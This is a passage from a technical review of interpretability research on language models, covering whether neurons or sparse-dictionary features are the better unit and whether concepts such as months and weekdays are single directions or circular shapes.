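Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. They examined what each neuron does in the network rather than whether the texts that activate it look alike. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use it, then grouped these small circuits into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one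 with a much larger causal effect than the others.

Three further tests concern sparsity and prediction:

- Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero on every forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- A judge model with a written description of a neuron could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the judge simulated the neuron's strong activations from the description, it recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

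These results need to be compared with results for random directions, because they don't favor neurons if any other direction would do as well. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. Tigges and colleagues include baselines with random directions, but none of their three headline figures compares neurons with those baselines. The 95%, for instance, is measured against random text, which makes the test easy for a neuron that responds to Colorado.

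*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), written through Anthropic's fellowship programme, added evidence from neurons' outputs. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so Shone and Dunlap studied that vector as well as the inputs that trigger the neuron. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John".

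They interpreted the vectors with a tool called the J-lens. As Elie describes in *J-space, open models*, the J-lens slightly changes the residual stream at one layer, records how the final layer moves, averages over many texts, and converts the result into token scores. By this measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The vectors also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

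### Whether "one main job" is the usual standard

The 90% and 1% figures measure different things. Cammarata counts poles and examines what activates them, whereas Shone and Dunlap count occasions and examine what the neuron adds. The John neuron has two unrelated triggers but one output, so it could fail Cammarata's test and pass Shone and Dunlap's.

SAE research has no single pass mark either. Cammarata reports that in the small one-layer model of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the rubric used there. The model, the rubric and the tools all changed between that result and the 90% figure, so the difference doesn't measure improvement on one scale. Cammarata also says that the percentage depends on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on what counts as "one thing". With only strong activations, and in small samples, about 97% of neurons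 looked like something other than an arbitrary mixture.

Ignoring weak activations is fairer than it may seem, because an SAE latent normally has a negative bias followed by a ReLU, which already removes them. *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* raised this point early on and concluded that neurons and random directions should be treated the same way in a comparison.

Shabalin and Piotrowski come closest to judging neurons and SAE-style features by the same standard. They compared neurons with *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. In an automated test, a judge had to pick out the texts that activate a unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the full range. It is therefore fair to say that a neuron has "one main job" when it activates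 strongly, but SAE-style features keep their meaning at weaker activations than neurons do.

Many transcoder features also turned out to be copies of neurons. Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a distinct cluster of features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. These features were a minority of each dictionary but accounted for around half of all feature activations in late layers. They also made up most of the features that reappeared in a second training run.

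### Replies and gaps

Some early replies to Cammarata's essay objected more to its framing than to its data. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton could be right even if most neurons are readable, because labelling neurons doesn't explain how they work together.

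inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, put numbers on the size of that task. The study covered 23 open models and asked how many neurons each must keep on every token if the loss may rise by 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

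Tigges and colleagues had also left one always-active expert untouched. If that expert is counted, their model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. These findings all concern sparsity, and the author has not yet tested the 90% figure itself.

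The choice of texts matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability is meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It proposes testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt.

Neurons also miss some concepts altogether. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neurons separated texts with and without the phrase almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.988. But the text that activated each of these neurons most strongly contained the phrase close to 0% of the time, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. A neuron can correlate with a phrase without representing it, so a high AUROC is not enough to show that it represents the phrase.

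Other concepts are spread over several neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond, and each also serves other functions. Transcoder features that mix two to four neurons isolate "red" more cleanly. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, an early SAE study, found that single neurons explained only 4% of its features well and that 92% were spread densely over many neurons. This is hard to reconcile with the later transcoder results, though the models and tools differ. The study also leaves open whether the network uses the dense features. Shabalin and Piotrowski have the same doubt about some of their own features.

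### When to use neurons and when to train a dictionary

Neurons are the better starting point for finding which parts of the network caused an output, for MLPs in the middle and late layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest keeping roughly the 64 strongest activations in a layer and treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In their tests, a model that ran on these neurons predicted the original's next-token probabilities better than one that ran on transcoders. This did require some training, because the neurons did worse without a learned linear correction to the MLP's output. The transcoders were better at reconstructing the MLP's output, so the choice depends on whether one wants to preserve the model's behaviour or its activations.

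*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a trained probe is the better choice for anyone who has labels and only needs a detector.

A dictionary makes more sense for the residual stream, which has no natural axes. It is also better in early layers, where few transcoder features match neurons, and for rare, specific concepts such as phrases. Anyone who trains a dictionary on an MLP should still compare it with thresholded neurons, as both Arora and colleagues and Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend.

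Neither neurons nor learned features show by themselves what shape a concept has. Llama-3.1-8B relies on 28 neurons in one layer to add numbers, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that copy them. Removing those features' contribution cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The neurons follow waves of different periods and write into a shared low-dimensional subspace. One can describe each neuron correctly and still miss the wave, because the neurons represent it together.

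## Testing whether a concept is a single direction

The 28 neurons that carry addition in Llama-3.1-8B write into a shared subspace, which suggests that some concepts need more than one direction. Testing this first requires specifying the claim. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) discusses the distinction between a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, and a weak version, in which some are. One counterexample would refute the strong version, but no counterexample can refute the weak version, because it allows for features that aren't directions.

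Lee and colleagues propose testing one feature at a time and naming the model, layer, feature and texts used. The result can depend on the choice of feature. In OthelloGPT, linear probes for black and white stones were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. Testers should also say whether they are claiming that a probe can read the feature or that the network uses it.

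The shape of the activations alone gives the weakest evidence on whether a concept is a single direction. Changing the activations and observing the output gives stronger evidence, and the strongest comes from testing a linear account of how the concept is stored against a rival account.

### Irreducible features

A concept that fills a plane might be nothing more than two ordinary features side by side. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave a definition that excludes such cases. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a point, in one or more dimensions, to every input on which it is active. The feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates produces either of these situations:

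- The coordinates fall into two groups that are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The distribution is a mixture of two pieces that don't overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own direction and only one could be active at a time.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can split it. A circle on which every angle θ is equally likely is irreducible. Its coordinates cos θ and sin θ are uncorrelated but not independent, because cos θ = 1 means sin θ must be 0. The coordinates remain dependent however the axes are rotated. The circle also has no lower-dimensional piece to split off, since a straight line meets it in at most two points.

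Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the two groups of coordinates over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much one group reveals about the other. It is zero for independent features. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points f that fit in a narrow band around a line:

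largest value, over all v and c, of P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] ).

With ε set to 0.1, a uniform circle has a mixture index of about 0.22. Seven equally common points, evenly spaced on the circle, have a mixture index of 2/7, or about 0.29, because a band can contain two of them. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues used SAEs built for single directions. Two atoms can span a plane, but most points in it would then need both to be active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours more atoms, pointing in different directions around the plane, and neighbouring atoms have high cosine similarity. So they grouped atoms by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the result in planes spanned by its principal components (the directions of greatest variance).

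In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century were each arranged in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. The circle usually lay in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity and set the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

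Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few other interpretable examples. The scores also measure only statistical dependence, so two fixed directions can count as one irreducible feature if their strengths depend on each other in a way that no rotation removes.

### Moving an activation around the circle

A model can represent weekdays in a circle and still fail at most weekday arithmetic. GPT-2 has such a circle, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", compared with 31 for Mistral 7B and 29 for Llama 3 8B. On similar questions about months, Mistral 7B correctly answered 125 of 144 and Llama 3 8B answered 143.

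Engels and colleagues tested whether the two better models use their circles. They fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α is the day's number. They then moved the activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. If the model then answered as though the prompt had named the other day, the two coordinates were enough to specify the day. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer followed the point's angle.

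The plane found by grouping SAE atoms worked nearly as well as the one fitted to the task. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score exceeded the original answer's by an average of 2.01 with the SAE's plane and 2.58 with the fitted plane. When the same two planes were applied at layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave a gap of 2.32, but the fitted plane had no useful effect.

These interventions show that the model uses the starting day encoded in the plane, but not that it does the arithmetic by rotating around the circle. Feucht and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama answers such questions using base-10 addition, even though it represents the concepts on a circle.

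### The gaps between the weekdays

Engels and colleagues examined the gaps between the seven weekdays on the circle. They found that "very early" shifted a weekday's activation towards the previous day and "very late" shifted it towards the next. They took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but came to a different conclusion. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as much as clock times did.

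They then gave the model sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and read off the hour it predicted. Moving the activation halfway to the next weekday changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance outside the plane, along the difference between late and early prompts, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model evidently represents the time of day outside the plane of the weekday circle.

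Uncertainty about the day doesn't produce activations in the gaps between the days' lines either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the line running from the centre to one of the days, and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. At even odds, its distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when the prompt left no doubt about the day.

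In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were at first scattered widely across the plane. Gupta and colleagues swapped the other six weekdays into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius and left seven clear clusters. Most of the scatter had come from context that shifted the activations for all seven days together.

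They also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect layer 28. The effect was weakest along seven spokes, one through each day of the week, and stronger between them. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because the output scores of the day tokens account for part of the pattern, and nobody has established that low sensitivity always marks a state the network uses.

Seven spokes fit the linear picture much better than a continuous ring does. Each day has a fixed direction, and the distance from the centre acts like a latent measuring how definite the day is. An SAE with one atom per weekday would describe this well, although its list of atoms would not show that the directions form a circle. But weekdays are discrete, so they are the kind of concept most likely to form separate spokes. Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

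### Storing position by magnitude

The weekday circle lies in its own plane. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a form of storage in which different features instead share the same subspace and differ only in scale. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and update a single state vector, to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and repeat them.

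A simplified version with two symbols shows the idea. Let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and store a sequence by adding the first symbol at full size to the second at one-tenth size:

AA = (1.1, 0), AB = (1, 0.1), BA = (0.1, 1), BB = (0, 1.1).

The larger entry identifies the first symbol. Subtracting that symbol at full size leaves the second, so a network can peel off one symbol after another. Csordás and colleagues call this kind of encoding an *onion representation*.

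No linear probe can read the second symbol directly. A probe with weights (w₁, w₂) that gives higher scores when the second symbol is A would have to score AA above BB, which requires w₁ > w₂, and BA above AB, which requires w₂ > w₁. The state is still a sum of vectors, but the vectors for "A comes first" and "A comes second" have the same direction and differ only in length.

Csordás and colleagues compared the onion account with two linear ones, in which the network keeps a separate subspace for each position or for each pair of neighbouring symbols. They tested all three by editing the network's state after it had read a sequence and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. For the onion account, they learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. To replace a symbol, they subtracted the old symbol's vector from the new one's, multiplied the difference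 by the scale for that position, and added the result to the state.

| Account of storage | 48 neurons | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

All the networks learned the task, and the smallest got 95% of sequences correct. Only the onion account explains how the two smallest did it. In those two, the gates that admit new tokens closed gradually, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. A subspace for each position worked well only in the networks with more than 270 neurons, which is the number of combinations of nine positions and 30 symbols.

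The onion edits also worked in large networks whose storage is linear, so their success alone is weak evidence that the small networks store information nonlinearly. The main evidence is that linear edits failed in the small networks. They probably didn't fail because of a flaw in the search for subspaces, since the same search succeeded on equally small networks that solved the task without receiving their own outputs as inputs.

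This is a clear counterexample to the strong hypothesis, but it has not been found in large language models so far. The September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists storage by magnitude only for GRUs. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. They suspect that transformers could develop something similar because they need to pack many features into few dimensions. But they point out that an onion representation suits a network that reads its memory in order, while a language model often needs items in any order.

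### Splitting an activation along its tangent space

Both previous approaches start with a particular concept. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that can be run on any activation without choosing a concept first. The test uses the directions in which an activation moves when the input changes slightly. These directions form the *tangent space* at that activation.

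Suppose an activation is (z, cos θ, sin θ), where z is the strength of an ordinary linear feature and θ is a position on a circle. At z = 2 and θ = 0, the activation is (2, 1, 0). Changing z moves it along (1, 0, 0) and changing θ moves it along (0, 0, 1), so these two directions span the tangent space. The activation's tangent part is (2, 0, 0), which is the linear feature's contribution. The remainder, called the normal part, is (0, 1, 0), which is the circle's contribution. The linear feature lies in the tangent part because changing its strength moves the activation along the feature's own direction.

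Mackey and colleagues checked this on a small 16-dimensional network that both added numbers modulo 53 and reconstructed a sparse list of eight numbers. The network used two circles for the addition. With only the tangent part of its activations, it still reconstructed the list almost perfectly but added no better than chance. With only the normal part, it could still add but reconstructed the list poorly. The circles and the list together needed only 12 of the 16 dimensions, so the network had no superposition to complicate the split.

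The tangent space in a language model is not known in advance, so Mackey and colleagues estimated it by finding tokens with similar embeddings and calculating how small moves between them would change the activation at a later layer. They then applied the J-lens, which turns an activation into token scores, to each part separately. They recorded how highly the J-lens ranked the relevant token on six sets of test prompts.

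For Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part gave better rankings than the whole activation on five sets and equal rankings on the sixth, poetry. For OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B, the tangent part was better on the sets about translation, typing errors and word associations. On arithmetic, however, the normal part gave better rankings than the whole activation in OLMo, and either part alone did worse than both together in LLaMA. These arithmetic results fit other evidence that models use curved shapes to represent numbers.

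Mackey and colleagues call the split a heuristic. If the circle in the example could also grow and shrink, (0, 1, 0) would become one of the directions of movement, the circle's contribution would move into the tangent part, and the test would wrongly classify it as linear. Engels and colleagues found such a shape, a cone, for weekdays. The result also depends on where the origin is, since shifting all activations changes the split. Mackey and colleagues defend the usual origin because RMSNorm measures length from it. The J-lens is itself a linear readout, so it may be better at finding linear content.

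### The atomic-feature theory

The most developed case for single directions comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They treat the linear representation hypothesis as a postulate, derive its consequences and test those. In their version there are M directions, at most K of them are active at once, and the sum is exact. The directions must also be distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable. Formally, for some fixed γ > 0,

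‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries,

where the columns of A are the directions. The three colour arrows in the plane satisfy this for K = 1. They fail for K = 2, because equal amounts of all three cancel out.

Their uniqueness theorem also assumes that the data are rich, meaning that every combination of K features occurs with freely varying strengths. Under these conditions, no dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K atoms per input. A dictionary with fewer than M atoms in total must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. Any dictionary with the same M and K is the original one in a different order. This is why Peng and colleagues call the directions *atomic*. If atoms exist, the theorem shows that there is little choice about what they are, but it doesn't show that they exist.

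A real SAE is probably much smaller than M and reconstructs activations only approximately. For this case Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of size m whose error is close to the best possible recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

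for some constant C. As the dictionary grows, it therefore recovers more and more of the list of atoms, starting with the commonest. The dictionary must use the right sparsity K, and no atom may always appear together with another.

They illustrate the reason with someone who sees a tree by a pavement every day. This person might invent one word for the pair, but describing a tree on its own would then take that word plus another to cancel the pavement, so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient.

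A further theorem covers parent and child concepts, such as "pet" with "cat" and "dog", where the child is never active without the parent. It shows that a large enough dictionary has a latent for the parent and one for each child, each firing on the same inputs as its concept. This doesn't contradict Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary breaks up such pairs, because that proof assumes a penalty that grows with latent activation. Here there is no penalty as long as the dictionary uses no more than K atoms.

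### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested three consequences on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on about 90 million texts.

One prediction is that the atoms of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues counted two atoms as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. They found that about 70% of the atoms in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match at all five larger sizes. Chance can't explain this, because two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The share was 60% in one model and 66% in the other when they compared the latents' activity instead of the atoms' directions.

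SAEs trained on different texts should also share the atoms that are common in both. Across pairs of training collections, some of which overlapped, 26–59% of SAE atoms matched. For principal components from the same collections, the share was mostly 0% and never above 15%, so similar data alone doesn't explain the SAE matches.

The remaining prediction is that if a broad feature splits because the dictionary is too small to hold both the parent and its children, it should return in a larger dictionary. This happened with "starts with the letter a". At size 512, one latent responded to 88–100% of test words beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". At size 2,048, the best latent for "a" still responded to every "ah" word but only 24–39% of the others, which now had their own latents. At size 131,072, there was again a broad latent for "a", which responded to 93–100% of the words, as well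 as latents for the four letter pairs.

However, the larger SAEs also used more active latents (128 instead of 32). When Peng and colleagues gave the small SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the parent no longer disappeared. The disappearance therefore had more to do with using too few active latents than with dictionary size. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms did best at every level of three hierarchies covering spelling, geography and species.

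These results are evidence against SAE atoms being accidents of one training run, but they don't show that every feature is a fixed direction. About 30% of the atoms had no consistent match, and nobody has yet repeated the tests on the residual stream of a model that generates text. Stable atoms would also appear if concepts formed tight clusters, as the weekdays do, whatever the cause.

### How many features fit

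The theory requires a model to represent far more features than it has neurons. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many can fit. They distinguish linear representation from *linear accessibility*, which means that a linear probe can recover each feature's strength.

Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active at once, and d the number of neurons. If any method of reading is allowed, classical results show that d of the order of k log(m/k) is enough. If every feature must have a linear probe that is accurate to within a fixed error ε, Garg and colleagues prove that d must be at least of the order of

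(k² / log k) · log(m/k),

and that k² log m is enough.

The k² comes from interference. Up to k active features can disturb a probe, so each may contribute only about ε/k to its error. If the probes are the feature directions themselves, every pair of directions must overlap by less than ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions satisfy this once d is of the order of (k/ε)² log m. Garg and colleagues prove the lower bound by showing that other choices of probe can't do much better. With too few dimensions, some probe must respond with the same sign to many other features, and their effects add up.

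If the number of features active at once, k, is fixed, the total number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so limited capacity is not an argument against linear features. The number of neurons needed grows faster with k than with the total number of features. Doubling k roughly quadruples the neurons needed for linear probes, but only about doubles them for the best non-linear methods.

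The lower bound still holds if the probe has a bias and an activation function, like one latent of an SAE's encoder. The atomic theory's postulate requires only that some method can recover the strengths, so an atom could satisfy it even if a one-layer encoder can't read it reliably. The largest SAEs of Peng and colleagues used 128 active latents on vectors of 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions, and 128² is 16,384, which is more than either dimension. This suggests that such atoms could exist but doesn't prove it, because the bounds leave out constants and cover the worst combination of features.

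### Can fixed directions produce a circle?

Peng and colleagues accept that activations form circles and other curves, but argue that fixed directions with correlated strengths can produce these shapes. For example, a model could have twelve perpendicular directions, one for each month, and a date late in January could activate "January" strongly and "February" a little. As the date moves through the year, the activation would trace a closed curve in twelve dimensions, even though every feature is a direction.

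To support this, Peng and colleagues took the 366 dates of a leap year and kept only twelve month-related latents from their largest SAE. The latents alone, without the atoms' directions, reproduced a curved arrangement of the dates. Eight latents did the same for 374 colours. The researchers chose these latents by inspection.

The demonstration doesn't distinguish between the two views, because an SAE trained on a continuous circle would give the same result. For example, the latents of the three atoms on the circle of hues also trace a closed curve. The definition used by Engels and colleagues doesn't distinguish them either, because it counts strongly dependent strengths as a single irreducible feature.

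Retraining SAEs on different data could show whether hues are built from atoms or stored as a continuous circle. If they are built from atoms, SAEs trained on mostly red images and on mostly blue ones should place their shared atoms at the same angles. If the network stores a circle, the atoms should move to wherever they most reduce the error on each dataset. The figures for shared atoms cover whole dictionaries, so they don't show which is true of colours and dates.

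The uniqueness theorem assumes that any K atoms can be active together, but on a circle only neighbours are. Another test is therefore to switch on the latents for January and July at once and see whether the model behaves as though the text had mentioned both months. The weekday experiments provide some indirect evidence. When a sentence made two days equally likely, the activations mostly stayed near one day's spoke rather than at the sum of the two, so the day features did not simply add in that case.

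## Predicting a concept's shape from symmetry in the data

Language models represent the months of the year in a circle, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces that circle to the text the models learn from. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on the number of months between them, so January and February appear together about as often as November and December. The paper proves that in a simple kind of language model, this regularity puts the months on circles, and that word counts alone determine the circles' sizes.

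### From word counts to vectors

The proof concerns *word embeddings*, the vectors that methods such as word2vec assign to words. Unlike an activation in a language model, a word's embedding is the same in every sentence. Training uses only one kind of evidence, which is how often each pair of words appears within a short distance of each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The normalised co-occurrence of the two words is

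Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

Mᵢⱼ is 0 if words i and j appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they appear together three times as often as that. Training makes the dot product of the two word vectors approximately equal to Mᵢⱼ, as far as the number of dimensions allows.

The matrix M therefore determines the geometry. An *eigenvector* of M is a list of numbers v, one for each word, that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where λ is the *eigenvalue*. When each eigenvector is scaled to length √λ, its entries give one coordinate of the word vectors.

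### Why equal gaps give a circle

Suppose n words sit on a dial and M depends only on the gap between them, so that Mᵢⱼ = C(j − i) and C(a) = C(−a). Try the wave vⱼ = cos(2πkj/n), which completes k cycles around the dial. With a for the gap j − i, entry i of Mv is

Σ C(a) cos(2πk(i + a)/n), summing over all gaps a.

The cosine of a sum expands into

cos(2πki/n) cos(2πka/n) − sin(2πki/n) sin(2πka/n).

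The sine terms for a and −a cancel, because C is the same for both. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

λₖ = Σ C(a) cos(2πka/n),

which doesn't depend on i. The wave is therefore an eigenvector. The same calculation for the sine wave gives the same eigenvalue, so each k supplies a cosine coordinate and a sine coordinate of equal size. Together they place the words on a circle of radius √(2λₖ/n).

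The constant wave (k = 0) has no sine partner. It gives every word the same coordinate, so subtracting the average vector removes it. If n is even, the wave with k = n/2 also has no partner, because its sine version is zero at every word. This wave alternates between 1 and −1 and adds a single coordinate of ±√(λ/n).

### A worked example with four seasons

Let the normalised co-occurrence be 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones:

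| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Autumn | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Winter | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by the cosine wave (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (1.4, 0, −1.4, 0), so the eigenvalue is 1.4. The sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue, and the alternating wave (1, −1, 1, −1) has 0.2. The seasons therefore lie on a circle of radius √(2 × 1.4/4), or about 0.84, with an alternating offset of √(0.2/4), or about 0.22:

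- spring (0.84, 0, 0.22)
- summer (0, 0.84, −0.22)
- autumn (−0.84, 0, 0.22)
- winter (0, −0.84, −0.22)

This shape looks like a circle from above and a saddle from the side. The months form a similar saddle in three dimensions, which researchers call a Pringle, after the crisp. The wave with k = 2 produces its rise and fall.

The size of each wave that symmetry allows depends on the co-occurrence counts. If opposite seasons appeared together more often than neighbouring ones, with values of 1, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.2 for gaps of zero to three seasons, the circle's eigenvalue would be 0.6 and the alternating wave's 1.8. The main contrast would then separate spring and autumn from summer and winter. In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of months falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between them, so the slowest waves are the largest and a plot of the first two principal components shows a circle.

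For historical years, which do not wrap around, a similar calculation gives waves with non-integer frequencies, and the years lie on an open, rippled curve. A linear probe can still read the year because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. The probe's squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the number of components it uses. A successful linear probe therefore does not prove that the network stores the years along a line.

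Karkada and colleagues compared their formulas with embeddings from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The shapes matched well, although the comparison with Gemma relies mainly on plots. For the Wikipedia embeddings, the formulas predicted the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute scale. One assumption behind the simple version fails for real text, where M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, because √λ is not real when λ is negative.

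### Erasing the months' own counts

To test whether the circle comes only from months appearing near each other, Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of M to zero, the value for words that co-occur as often as chance predicts. (Their abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the matrix, not the text.) They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the erased values.

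The information came from other words. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Each seasonal word has its own time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is Pᵢ(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is largest at zero. If words occur independently of each other at any given time of year, averaging over the year gives

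Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K depends only on g. Co-occurrence now depends on the gap for every pair of seasonal words, and not only for months. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of such words, while erasing the month–month counts changes only 144 entries, so the leading waves hardly move. This works only because the embeddings are compressed. With as many dimensions as words, the month vectors would reproduce the zeros.

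Karkada and colleagues recovered the order of the twelve months from ten strongly seasonal words, but not from the number words "one" to "seventeen". They had chosen the seasonal words by how well their vectors lined up with the months, which made success more likely. Adding more randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but more slowly.

### From dials to any group

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the result to other groups. Suppose that exactly one transformation in the group takes any given word in a family to any other. Suppose also that applying the same transformation g to both words of a pair leaves their co-occurrence unchanged:

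M(gx, gy) = M(x, y).

Then, informally, every coordinate of the embeddings is a constant multiple of an entry in one of the group's irreducible representations. The proof has the same structure as the one for waves, but it uses the defining property of a representation, ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), instead of expanding the cosine of a sum. As before, the text determines only which entries are large.

Storan and colleagues first checked the months, using 17 million words of Wikipedia. Averaging the entries of M with the same gap accounted for 87% of the variance in M's entries. The predicted positions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the actual ones, compared with 0.35 for shuffled month labels. The shuffled score is above zero because the comparison rotates each predicted plane to its best fit.

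The 12 major and 12 minor triads (three-note chords) have a larger symmetry group. Transposition moves all the notes by the same interval, while inversion mirrors them and turns major chords into minor ones. The resulting 24 transformations form the same group as the rotations and reflections of a 12-sided polygon, and the order in which they are applied matters. The theorem predicts two circles of equal radius in one plane, one for major chords and one for minor, with one circle rotated relative to the other by an angle that depends on the music.

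In 371 chorales by Bach, this symmetry explained 82% of the variance in chord co-occurrence with 19 adjustable numbers, compared with 300 in the full table. An alternative symmetry group from music theory, also with 19 numbers, explained 44%. In the leading plane, predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled labels. Transposing a chord by one semitone rotates it by 150 degrees in that plane. Transposing it by seven semitones, a fifth, rotates it by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and the plane shows the circle of fifths.

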